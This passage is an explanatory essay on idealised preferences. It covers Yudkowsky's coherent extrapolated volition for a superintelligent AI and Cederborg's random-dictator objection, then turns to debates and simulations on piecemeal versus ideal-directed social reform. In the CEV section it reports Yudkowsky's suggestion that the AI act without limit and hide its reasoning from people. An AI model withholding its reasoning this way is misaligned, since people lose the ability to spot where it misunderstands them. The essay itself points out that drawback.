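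Beaulieu (1997) replies that people's ideals are already part of what motivates them. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen. This reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

In 2005 David Enoch raised a more basic objection. He argued that correcting people's desires makes sense if the desires are evidence of what is good for them, but not if the desires themselves make it good. In the same way, if a watch's reading determined the time, the reading could not be wrong and nobody would have a reason to repair the watch. Anyone who idealises therefore seems to assume an independent standard of value, which full-information theories were supposed to do without.

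Although Sobel had earlier criticised idealising, he defends it against this argument. Suppose researchers want to know which ice cream someone likes best. They have her rinse her mouth between samples and make sure she is equally hungry each time. These steps are meant to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and they don't depend on any view about which one she ought to prefer. Someone who wants a thing only because she misunderstands it does not, in a sense, want that thing as it really is. Nor is an informed desire alien to her just because she doesn't have it yet. Visitors ask locals about restaurants without feeling that the answers threaten their identity.

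This is a convincing defence of giving people facts. It gives much less support to the other changes some theories require, such as making a person calmer or more empathetic, because these change the taster as well as her impression of the ice cream.

### How coherent extrapolated volition works

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies idealisation to everyone alive and has a superintelligent AI act on the result. The 2004 proposal describes a goal but not the engineering. Based on the proposal and Yudkowsky's later explanations, the process would go roughly as follows.

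1. The AI builds a model that predicts how each person makes decisions.
2. Within the model, it separates what the person wants from what he believes, and replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones. The man with the bleach now asks for water.
3. It runs the model for longer, so that the simulated person considers more arguments. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation.
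4. It gives the simulated person better knowledge of himself and perhaps more self-control. Someone who thinks he wants to ban green shoes for the public good might discover that he is mostly bitter towards people who wear them.
5. It compares the results across people and looks for wishes that agree.

The 2004 version also includes people's wish to be better than they are and the influence they would have on each other as they grew up together. Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate what each person would become in isolation.

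The second step alone is very hard, because brains don't store wants and beliefs separately. Yudkowsky concedes in his comment on the ideal-adviser post that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy. The AI would also have to avoid simulating people in so much detail that the simulations were themselves people. Yudkowsky thought that approximate results might be enough. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on something, without knowing how any particular person would decide.

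He defined three quantities to measure how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education before agreeing, and at a long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

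### Strong and weak wishes

A wish is coherent, in Yudkowsky's sense, if many people's extrapolated selves strongly share it, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly oppose it. He suggests that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but suppose we score each person's wish from 0 to 10 for strength and halve the score if the wish is muddled. Out of 100 people, 60 with a muddled wish of strength 2 would total 60 points, and 10 with a clear wish of strength 9 would total 90.

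Arbital uses this feature to reassure people who care about animals. Most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small group who felt strongly could use most of their influence to prevent it, and would probably succeed without needing to seize control of the AI.

Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

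These rules are the most precise part of the proposal, but before he had finished the paper he stopped treating them as a necessary part of how CEV would start. He came to think that if the starting rules demanded compromise on everything, people could never agree to replace them. He kept the rules only as a possible feature of the world that CEV might create.

### Where wishes diverge

If people's extrapolated wishes differ, the AI is supposed to leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to save them from a machine that would turn them into paperclips, but they would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. If the disagreement depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep those options open.

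This works for toppings because everyone can have a different pizza. When people disagree about abortion or the treatment of animals, it is less clear what leaving the matter alone means, because doing nothing lets one side have its way.

If hardly any wishes agreed, the AI should shut down safely rather than force an answer. The programmers could then try a different definition of what people want, but Yudkowsky would allow only about three attempts, because anyone who kept trying definitions until they liked the answer would be choosing it themselves.

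He expected a fair amount of agreement, partly because many quarrels rest on factual mistakes that the AI would correct. He also thought that love adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't. If two peoples hate each other, their wishes cancel, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone reinforce each other. But hatred can also add up when a large majority despises a small minority, because most of it is directed at the same group.

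Yudkowsky took seriously a version of this danger in which 80% of people might turn out, even after extrapolation, to be selfish enough to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. In the 2004 paper, he suggested a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or stop it. But an ancient Greek judge who saw a future without glorious deaths in battle might have stopped it in horror.

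Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then check whether the project's contributors would approve the result, judging by their own extrapolated wishes. If they would not, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject this result too, the AI would shut down. The second attempt resembles Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences. The safeguard also gives the contributors an extra vote, which the proposal was partly meant to deny them.

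### Agreeing on a procedure

CEV is meant to appeal to people who want very different futures. Arbital compares them to two scientists, one of whom thinks an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, or with a compromise halfway between the exponents. But both might agree to program in the rules of scientific inference and let the AI work out the mass.

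Yudkowsky applies the same idea to imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. They could more usefully tell him to act on what a wiser version of himself would want and to include everyone in the world, including Muslims. The programmers and the American should then both follow that advice.

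This is a good argument for a procedure that doesn't specify who wins. It works best before anyone knows the result, as Arbital acknowledges, because someone who learns she will lose has a reason to withdraw. People can also guess how the choice of procedure will affect the result and fight over the procedure instead. A commenter on the page argues that giving every living person equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of the investors, researchers and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs.

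The comparison with electrons also assumes that there is a fixed answer to find. The two scientists can trust their method because an electron's mass doesn't depend on who measures it, but an extrapolated wish may depend on the order of the arguments and on how long the AI runs the model.

### Why Yudkowsky would not start with it

Yudkowsky would leave CEV for a second advanced AI, because an AI that acts on its own without limit, as CEV requires, is much harder to make safe than one that carries out a specific task. Phrases such as "know more" are also hard to define without relying on human values. Arbital suggests that programmers might first need to build an AI that can learn goals, then teach it to understand what people mean by their instructions, and only then instruct it to carry out CEV. They would be unlikely to get all of this right the first time.

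CEV's remaining role is as a commitment that rival groups could make now, to aim for it once a limited AI had removed the immediate danger. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky went further, writing that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of present intelligence to attempt at all, even with a long time to think.

### The random-dictator objection

He wrote that note in response to Thomas Cederborg, who had found a serious flaw in one way of combining people's extrapolated wishes. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, examines a version that uses Bostrom's parliament. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain and vote on what the AI should do. No lottery takes place, but the delegates must bargain as if one would settle the vote, with each vote equally likely to be drawn. They therefore act as if a random person will become dictator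 unless they reach a deal.

The imaginary lottery exists to protect minorities. Without it, 51% of the delegates could do anything they liked to the other 49%. The lottery gives even a small group some chance of winning, so the others have a reason to offer that group something.

Now suppose that 1% of people are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer. Give the best future a value of 1 for the other 99%, an empty future 0, and the fanatics' hell −100. To keep the sum simple, suppose the 99% all want the same future. If bargaining fails, they expect

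$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is slightly worse than nothing, so their delegates would accept a deal that gives the fanatics, who are one per cent of the population, permanent control of all the world's resources, as long as the fanatics promise not to hurt anybody.

More generally, if hell is $h$ times as bad as the best future is good, a share $s$ of fanatics can do this when

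$$(1-s) - sh < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{1}{1+h}$$

For $h = 100$ the threshold is 1 in 101, just under 1%. For $h = 1{,}000$ it is 1 in 1,001.

The fanatics in Cederborg's own example insist on punishing people, but they accept a guaranteed lesser punishment in place of a small chance of the maximum one. If the maximum is −10,000, the others expect about −99 from the lottery, so their delegates would vote for a guaranteed −98. The delegates would then unanimously agree to give everyone outside the 1% a fate almost as bad as the hell in the first calculation. A cleverer AI makes this worse, because it can think of worse maximum punishments.

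The parliament responds to how much a group cares, regardless of what it cares about, so the feature that lets a few people protect animals also lets a few people torment everyone else. A rule against empty threats would not help, because the fanatics aren't bluffing. The flaw also doesn't depend on errors in the extrapolation, since Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly.

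Yudkowsky accepted the objection. He called it more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator, and added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

To fix this, Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about a particular person, say Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish him fails both tests, so they can't use it to threaten him. Unlike Harsanyi, Cederborg doesn't need a list of antisocial feelings, because the second test relies on Steve's own approval.

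The repair still needs careful definitions. Some fanatics might sincerely believe that punishment would save Steve's soul, and count that as concern for him. If Steve were a murderer, his victim's family might reasonably want him in prison without his approval. Ordinary law already faces hard cases like these, and a rule that handled them imperfectly would still be a great improvement on the original.

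Cederborg then rejects any AI that does what a group wants, because a single person has almost no control over which of the group's wishes about him the AI adopts. His example shows only that bargaining from a random-dictator baseline is disastrous, and other methods would need their own test.

### Does extrapolation make agreement harder?

In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong argues that the further CEV extrapolates towards people's ideals, the harder agreement becomes. He considers a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. Their beliefs reveal little about whether they are rude or kind to their neighbours, more about how they vote, and a great deal about how they would redesign the universe if they could. Armstrong expects that each one's paradise would be hell for the others. He would instead find the common ground between people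 as they are and extrapolate from that, which is closer to Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition.

One commenter replies that grand ideals diverge because people never have to live with them. An AI would have the simulated Marxist anticipate what daily life in his utopia would actually be like, and he might not like it. Another commenter replies that people with different values could still agree to cooperate. A third doubts the starting point, because good manners among neighbours may reflect social pressure more than shared values.

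Nobody has evidence about extrapolation on this scale. Deliberative polls are a very mild version of it, and they usually didn't bring people closer to agreeing on the best option. This is a reason to doubt that information and argument alone would produce consensus, though it doesn't support Armstrong's strong claim.

Combining people's views before extrapolating them also has a drawback. If the common ground among the ancient Greeks included accepting slavery, extrapolating from it would give the slaves' objections little chance to count.

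### Whether people should do their own growing

Goertzel used a story about Fred and Susie to object that extrapolation skips the process by which people become wiser. Samantha Atkins raised a similar objection in correspondence with Yudkowsky, asking why humanity should not improve itself instead of receiving a solution from outside.

He answered that CEV was meant to give humanity breathing space to grow up. He compared it to emergency first aid and guessed that people would want it to set a few simple background rules, not to run their lives. Once they were wise enough, their direct votes would take over. He also denied that it would have any moral authority, so someone who disagreed with the result would have no duty to change her mind. He thought that the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because they would then stop working out their own philosophy.

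This answers much of Goertzel's complaint, since an AI that only prevented disasters would leave Fred to deal with his own marriage problems. But if the AI hides its reasoning, people can't point out where it has misunderstood them. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate much further than he would let a friend, because he expected the AI to be better at extrapolating and to have no urge to meddle. People would have to trust that both were true.

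Railton's example of Lonnie, a traveller, suggests how people can approach an ideal without anyone working it out for them. Lonnie tries various drinks on his journeys, feels better after the clear ones and gradually comes to want them, as his informed self would have recommended. This kind of learning requires clear feedback and survivable mistakes, so it works for Lonnie but not for the man with the bleach.

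## Small improvements or a distant ideal: arguments and simulations

Railton's traveller Lonnie found the right drink by trial and error. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a society can improve itself in the same way or needs an ideal to aim at.

### The case for small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper defended piecemeal engineering against attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He thought that people who could never agree on the perfect society could often agree to fight an existing evil, such as disease or unemployment. A government that changes one institution, for example by introducing unemployment insurance, can see whether the change worked and correct it, but if it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

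Popper also worried that a plan for a whole society would take so long that its leaders would be tempted to silence people who complained. The leaders would then miss the complaints that could have helped them discover their mistakes. They might also change their minds about the ideal before they reached it, and the steps they had already taken might lead away from the new one.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a more everyday argument in his 1959 essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". Textbooks told officials to rank their aims, list every possible policy and pick the best. Lindblom observed that officials instead compared a few policies that differed slightly from the present one, and he thought they were right to. A transport official may not know how much he values low fares against frequent buses in general, but he can say whether one more bus an hour is worth another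 10p on the fare.

People with different aims can also agree on a small step. In Lindblom's example, American liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance to strengthen public welfare, while conservatives wanted to extend it to reduce union demands on private pensions. Yehezkel Dror, another political scientist, objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method suits only places where present policies are already fairly satisfactory, because a slightly changed version of a terrible policy will still be terrible.

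Amartya Sen compared societies to mountains. Someone can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Denali by measuring both, without knowing that Everest is taller than either. In the same way, a government can judge that abolishing slavery would make its society more just without describing a perfectly just one.

Sen also denied that a description of the ideal would be enough. Wiens (2017) explains in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor* that societies can fall short of perfection in liberty, equality, welfare or security, and that we can know what perfection looks like without knowing how much each shortfall matters. Being similar to the best option can even be a drawback. Sen's example is a person who likes red wine best and white wine second but would hate a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red than white wine is.

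### How one improvement can block another

John Simmons replied that reformers need to know whether each of two lesser peaks is on the way to the highest one, as well as which of the two is higher. Suppose the council can afford either a new central bus station or land for interchanges in the suburbs. The station would improve the present routes at once, while the interchanges would be useful only if the council later replaced those routes with a grid, so the station is the better choice when both are compared with the present. But once shops have opened around the station and passengers have got used to it, the council will find it much harder to switch to the grid, even if the grid would have been better for almost everyone.

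This argument shows that a local gain can be a mistake, but to avoid the mistake the council has to know that the grid would be better and that the station would block it. So Simmons's case for using an ideal is only as strong as the council's knowledge of what comes after the next step.

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a reason to be careful even when the ideal is clear. In their 1956 theory of the second best, they argued that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer best.

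Suppose that carrying one more bus passenger costs the council £3, and that each car journey costs other road users £4 in delays. Ideally, passengers would pay £3 and drivers £4, but the council has no power to charge drivers. If it sets the bus fare at £3, it meets one of the two conditions. If it sets the fare at £1 instead, drivers who value the bus at between £1 and £3 more than driving will switch. Each switch costs the council £3 but saves other road users £4, so once the driver's own benefit is included, the total gain is between £2 and £4. The £1 fare is therefore better than the £3 fare, even though it is further from the ideal.

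The example is a problem for both sides. It shows that copying one part of an ideal can do harm, but also that the council can't judge each reform separately, because a £3 fare would be right if drivers paid for the delays they cause. The stepwise method can handle this if the council compares whole situations, including present road charges, and rechecks the fare whenever those charges change.

### Gaus's choice

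Gaus turned the mountain metaphor into a model in his book *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) and restated it in a reply to critics. In the model, each possible society has a score for justice and a position that depends on how similar its institutions are to those of other societies. Together, the scores and positions form a landscape.

How useful an ideal is depends on the shape of this landscape. If there is one smooth peak, reformers can reach it by always going uphill, so they don't need to know where it is. If scores jump at random between neighbouring societies, reformers can't tell from getting closer to the ideal whether the next step will help. An ideal is a useful guide only when there are several peaks but similar societies still tend to have similar scores.

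Gaus expects real societies to have several peaks because their institutions interact. He borrows a model from the biologist Stuart Kauffman in which an organism has $N$ genes and the effect of each depends on $K$ others. When $K$ is 0, each gene can improve separately and there is only one peak. As $K$ rises, a change that helps alongside one set of genes does harm alongside another, and the number of peaks grows.

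His example is a society that organises public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs. It can run each by the market, by a bureaucracy or by democratic vote, which gives $3^4 = 81$ possible societies. With ten areas there would be 59,049. At present, a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets handle the other three areas, and this arrangement scores 50. A group of socialists wants markets for private goods and votes on everything else, which they score at 100.

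If the society starts voting on public goods, its institutions will be closer to the socialists' ideal, but rich people may dominate the votes, and the score falls to 40. If it instead lets officials set incomes, the score rises to 60, but the socialists regard this as a step away from the ideal because it gives power to experts instead of voters. Reformers often have to choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a much less certain ideal, a dilemma Gaus calls "The Choice".

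The numbers allow a rough test. If the move to 40 leads to the ideal with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the society at 40, it beats a certain 60 when

$$40 + 60p > 60, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If the supposed ideal would actually score only 70, $p$ has to exceed two-thirds. This calculation leaves out the years spent at 40, which make the ideal even less attractive.

Gaus thinks reformers can seldom estimate such probabilities, because people understand societies like their own much better than distant ones. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found some evidence for this in his large studies of political forecasting, where experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Gaus also expects people to revise their ideal as they get closer and learn more, so they may find they have already passed it.

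The dilemma also depends on how people measure similarity. If the socialists counted the areas in which a society differs from their ideal, letting officials set incomes would leave the count at three, so the step would no longer lead away from the ideal. Gaus treats this as a reason to welcome people with different views of society, since some of them may see a route that others have missed. He admits that such people will probably never agree on a single ideal.

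### Do reformers really face it?

David Estlund rejects the demand that an ideal be useful. Räikkä (2017) reports in *Gaus on Ideal Justice* that Estlund thinks a theory of justice can be true even if nobody should adopt its principles as practical goals. He seems right that such a theory can be true, which supports philosophers who study perfect justice for its own sake. But this gives a government no reason to use the theory to guide policy.

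Wiens has a different objection, which is that Gaus assumes each society's score from the start. The model describes how to reach the highest-scoring society, but not how anyone could justify ranking it highest. In Wiens's view, philosophers justify an ideal by taking a set of possible societies, ruling out those that conflict with their assumptions about how people behave, and choosing the best of the rest by some principles. Gaus prefers an "Open Society", in which people with different ideals live under shared rules, but he could be choosing it in the same way. If so, it is also an ideal, and it could distract people from other improvements just as much as the ideals he criticises.

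Gaus replies that this makes ideals too easy to find, since every set of options has a best member, however bad they all are. He also thinks it makes them too hard to find, because proving that a society is the best possible would mean comparing it with every other. His reply defends his use of the word "ideal", but it doesn't explain where the scores come from. A council that relied on residents' preferences would have to get its scores from surveys and an aggregation rule, both of which introduce errors.

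Followers of Rawls doubt that the dilemma comes up much in practice. Neufeld and Watson, in *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, point out that Gaus's historical examples are mainly communist movements. They list reforms for the United States, including public funding of election campaigns, universal health care and limits on inheritance. Each looks like an improvement now and also seems to bring the country closer to Rawls's preferred system, which spreads ownership of property and capital widely. In their account, citizens begin with local injustices, check that their proposals fit together and gradually form a picture of a just society, so nobody has to sacrifice nearby gains to pursue the ideal.

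Gaus answers that reforms that can coexist may still interact badly. That is possible, but it doesn't show that these reforms would do so. Neufeld and Watson are right to ask for examples, but their own list depends on predictions that they admit could be wrong.

Räikkä adds that some apparent dilemmas are shortages of money or time. He imagines a school principal who sets up one committee to end bullying and another to deal with the bullying that continues. She runs out of money, and neither committee finishes its work. The two aims are compatible, so with a larger budget she could have pursued both. Many social problems are like this, but the council's bus station would get in the way of the grid even if money were plentiful.

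### Two rules on a grid

These arguments don't establish how often small steps get stuck or how much value is lost on the way to an ideal. Hankins and colleagues built a simulation to investigate both. Each square of a 33 × 33 grid represents a possible society, and neighbouring squares represent similar societies. The two directions could stand for how widely a country shares political power and how centrally it plans its economy. Opposite edges join up, so no square is more than 16 moves from any other. A computer places a chosen number of peaks at random, gives every square a value that changes smoothly between neighbours, and ensures that one peak, the ideal, is higher than the rest.

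Simulated agents then move around the grid by one of two rules.

- A stepwise agent looks at the eight surrounding squares and moves to the most valuable. It stops when none is better than the square it is on.
- An ideal-directed agent finds the three surrounding squares that are closest to the ideal and moves to the most valuable of them, even if that means going downhill. It stops at the ideal.

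The ideal-directed rule is a compromise between planning the whole route in advance and always moving to the single closest square. Most squares have hundreds of millions of possible routes to the ideal, which makes it impractical to plan the whole route, as some philosophers imagine doing. An agent that always took the closest square would run into problems it could easily have avoided.

In the first experiment, Hankins and colleagues ran 500 trials for each odd number of peaks from 1 to 19. Each trial had a new landscape, on which 250 agents of each type started at random squares, for a total of 1.25 million agents per type. In the second experiment, they also removed between 3% and 39% of the squares, to represent societies that nobody could bring about. An ideal-directed agent in this experiment gets stuck if the three squares closest to the ideal are all missing. The second experiment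 took 65,000 trials and 16.25 million agents per type.

| | Stepwise, all squares | Ideal-directed, all squares | Stepwise, some missing | Ideal-directed, some missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that reach the ideal | 35% | 100% | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value, all agents (ideal = 100) | 73 | 100 | 70 | 79 |
| Average final value, failures only | 58 | none fail | 56 | 37 |
| Steps that go downhill | 0% | 17% | 0% | 19% |
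| Share of route below the starting value | 0% | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Agents that end below where they started | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The article at one point gives 73 as the average value of the lesser peaks where stepwise agents get stuck. By its own definition, however, that figure is an average over all stepwise agents, including the 35% that reached the ideal. The average for the failures, $x$, has to satisfy

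$$0.35 \times 100 + 0.65x = 73$$

which gives about 58. Getting stuck is therefore a good deal more costly than the article's sentence suggests.

Agents that moved at random did worse than both other types on every measure, so having some strategy is better than having none.

### What the averages hide

Even on landscapes with a single peak, only 54% of stepwise agents reached it. The landscapes contain flat areas, and an agent that starts on one finds nothing better nearby and stops. By the same calculation, these failures ended at only about 11% of the ideal's value. With nine or more peaks, only 29% of stepwise agents reached the ideal, but the failures ended at about 69% of its value, because an agent that misses the highest peak is more likely to find another decent one.

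With 6% of squares missing, 98% of ideal-directed agents reached the ideal, but with about a third missing, only 39% did. If the agents that failed in the second case also ended at 37 on average, the overall average would be about 62. Stepwise agents still averaged 64 with 39% of squares missing, so by this rough estimate the ideal-directed rule stops outperforming the stepwise rule when roughly a third of societies are out of reach.

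The ideal-directed rule also had worse failures. In a sample of 100 routes for each rule, the lowest final value was 30 for a stepwise agent and 6 for an ideal-directed one. Of the 78 ideal-directed agents that reached the ideal, 32 had to take more than three downward steps, and these 32 spent on average a third of their route below their starting value.

Someone who cares only about the average outcome should prefer the ideal-directed rule in the second experiment, since it averages 79 and the stepwise rule averages 70. Preferring the stepwise rule requires caring more about avoiding bad outcomes than about reaching the best one. Assuming that every stepwise failure ends at 56 and every ideal-directed failure ends at 37, the stepwise rule wins only if each point lost below 56 matters about two and a half times as much as each point gained above it. That much caution is not absurd for a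 government that could leave its people worse off.

These sums don't include how long people spend at each point. If each step took a generation, about one generation in six would see things get worse under the ideal-directed rule, even with no squares missing. The average value along the route was nearly the same for both rules, but it leaves out the time after the agent stops, when a society that has reached the ideal can go on enjoying it. The case for the ideal is stronger the longer people will live with the result and the more weight the present generation gives to those who come later.

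Hankins and colleagues don't claim to have settled the dispute, and they call the first experiment extremely generous to the ideal. Its agents know exactly where the ideal is, the ideal never moves, and everyone agrees on the value of every square. The second experiment changes only which squares are available. Both experiments also help the stepwise agents, which always know the exact value of neighbouring squares.

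### When values are estimates

A council that relies on surveys doesn't know these values exactly. Suppose it compares its timetable with eight variants, surveys a separate sample of 1,000 people about each of the nine, and all nine are in fact equally popular. The present timetable has a one-in-nine chance of scoring highest in the surveys, so a council that always chose the top-scoring option would change the timetable eight times out of nine for no benefit.

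The council would also expect too much from the change. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the variant that scores highest of the eight will appear about 2.3 points more popular than it is, on average, because the council has picked the one with the luckiest sample. The council can guard against this by surveying a new sample about the winner, or by changing the timetable only when a variant has a clear lead. But if it demands too large a lead, it will miss small improvements and stop before it reaches even a local peak.

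Occasional errors can help, since a mistaken step may move the council off a minor peak and onto a better slope. Such errors are also fairly easy to correct if the council measures again and can undo the step.

Errors about the ideal are harder to discover, because nobody has lived under it, and they may also be larger. Suppose a planner estimates the value of 1,000 distant societies that are all equally good, with independent errors and a standard error of 10 points. The one that looks best will seem about 32 points better than it is. An AI searching for an idealised target such as CEV by comparing predicted futures could make the same mistake on a larger scale. Hankins and colleagues note that philosophers usually identify an ideal by reasoning from principles instead. This avoids the bias from picking the highest estimate, but they still have to predict how the ideal's institutions would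 work.

The simulation gives a rough idea of how often the target must be right for the ideal-directed rule to match the stepwise one. Agents start at about 24% of the ideal's value on average. If an ideal-directed agent with the wrong target also ends up at 24%, and no squares are missing, the ideal-directed rule matches the stepwise average of 73% only if the target is right about 64% of the time. With some squares missing, the threshold is about 84%. If a wrong target would still be worth 50%, the 64% threshold falls to 46%. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because stepwise agents would also do worse if they had to estimate values. They still show that confidence in an ideal matters as much as how good the ideal is.

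Collective preferences may not form a fixed landscape at all, because policies can change what people want and majority votes can go in circles.

### How ambitious to be

Even without a precise ideal, reformers have to decide when a policy is good enough to stop looking for a better one. Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2025), in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*, model this as a search with a time limit. In each period, an agent either keeps its present strategy or tries another. It keeps the first one whose reward reaches a threshold $T$. Its reward in period $t$ is

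$$X_t = \begin{cases} \varphi X_{t-1} + (1-\varphi)\,\varepsilon_t & \text{if } X_{t-1} < T \\ X_{t-1} & \text{if } X_{t-1} \ge T \end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a random draw from the possible rewards, and $\varphi$ measures how similar each strategy is to the one before it. When $\varphi$ is 0, the landscape is as rugged as possible and every new strategy's reward is a fresh draw. When $\varphi$ is close to 1, the agent can change its reward only gradually.

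An agent that accepts the first option it tries gets the average reward, and so does one that is never satisfied. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold for accepting an option is above the average reward but finite. It rises when there is more time to search, because the agent can benefit from a good option for longer.

Aiming too high lowers the average reward more than aiming too low by the same amount. With 100 periods, a fully rugged landscape and rewards that follow a bell curve, the best threshold is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The equations then give an average reward of about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A threshold 1.4 standard deviations lower gives about 0.9, while one 1.4 higher gives about 0.2 because the agent usually runs out of time. Someone who is unsure what rewards are available should therefore be less ambitious.

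This gives only indirect support for some caution about ideals. Agents in the paper are uncertain about the range of possible rewards, but they know the exact reward of the strategy they are using. The model also has no penalty for switching strategies and no distant ideal for agents to move towards.

Landgren and colleagues recommend more ambition on a rugged landscape, because new strategies differ more there and some are very good. This seems to conflict with Gaus, who thinks ruggedness makes distant societies harder to predict. Both can be right, since the agents in the search model discover a strategy's reward by trying it, whereas Gaus's reformers have to predict it in advance. Ruggedness is therefore a good reason to try unfamiliar policies but a poor reason to commit to one before anyone has tried it.

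The paper also warns against looking only at more successful peers, because agents that did this set their standards too high and kept abandoning good strategies. A council that compares its buses only with Zurich's may do the same.

### Mixing the two

In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise he called mixed scanning. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other zooming in on areas that need a closer look. A government would occasionally review its general direction, then make small decisions within it. The council could ask every ten years whether it still wants routes through the centre, and adjust the timetable every year.

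Other philosophers would aim for a series of provisional ideals, each the best society they can foresee at the time. This approach acknowledges the limits of their foresight, but Popper's worry remains. If the target is likely to change, reformers have little reason to accept a large loss today to get closer to it. A provisional ideal is more useful for choosing between steps that look about equally good.

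Hankins and colleagues point out that a series of nearer targets may also lead away from the final ideal. Letting ideal-directed agents look beyond the three closest squares would stop them from getting stuck, but the more freedom they have, the more they resemble stepwise agents. Hankins and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model test mixed strategies and agents that are unsure where the ideal is.

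Experiments let people explore without moving everyone at once. Gaus compares this with a manufacturer that has most of its research teams make small improvements to its product and a few work on radical alternatives. Small improvements alone might have left Sony with the best possible Betamax video recorder. The radical teams will usually fail, but the firm can survive those failures because it doesn't depend entirely on them.

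An uncertain ideal can be worth trying even when it is not worth committing to, provided the experiment can be stopped. Suppose the grid has a one-in-three chance of being worth £30 million a year more than the present routes, and a two-in-three chance of being worth £20 million a year less. If the council has to commit for ten years, it can expect to lose about £33 million. If it can try the grid for a year and then go back, it can expect to gain about £87 million over the same period, because it will keep the grid only if the grid works. Even if going back costs £50 million, the expected gain is about £53 million.

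This is an argument for keeping options open, for example by giving new laws an expiry date or leasing out an old depot instead of selling it. But a rule that makes mistakes easier to undo also makes good policies easier to undo. Residents also may not reorganise their lives around a bus route that could be withdrawn next year. If they don't, a trial of the route would underestimate how popular it could become.

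Small trials can also mislead when the parts of an ideal depend on each other. If the council tries the grid in one district, passengers will still have to change to the old routes at its edge, and the grid may look like a failure even if it would work well across the city. A fair test would need a district large enough for most journeys to begin and end inside it.
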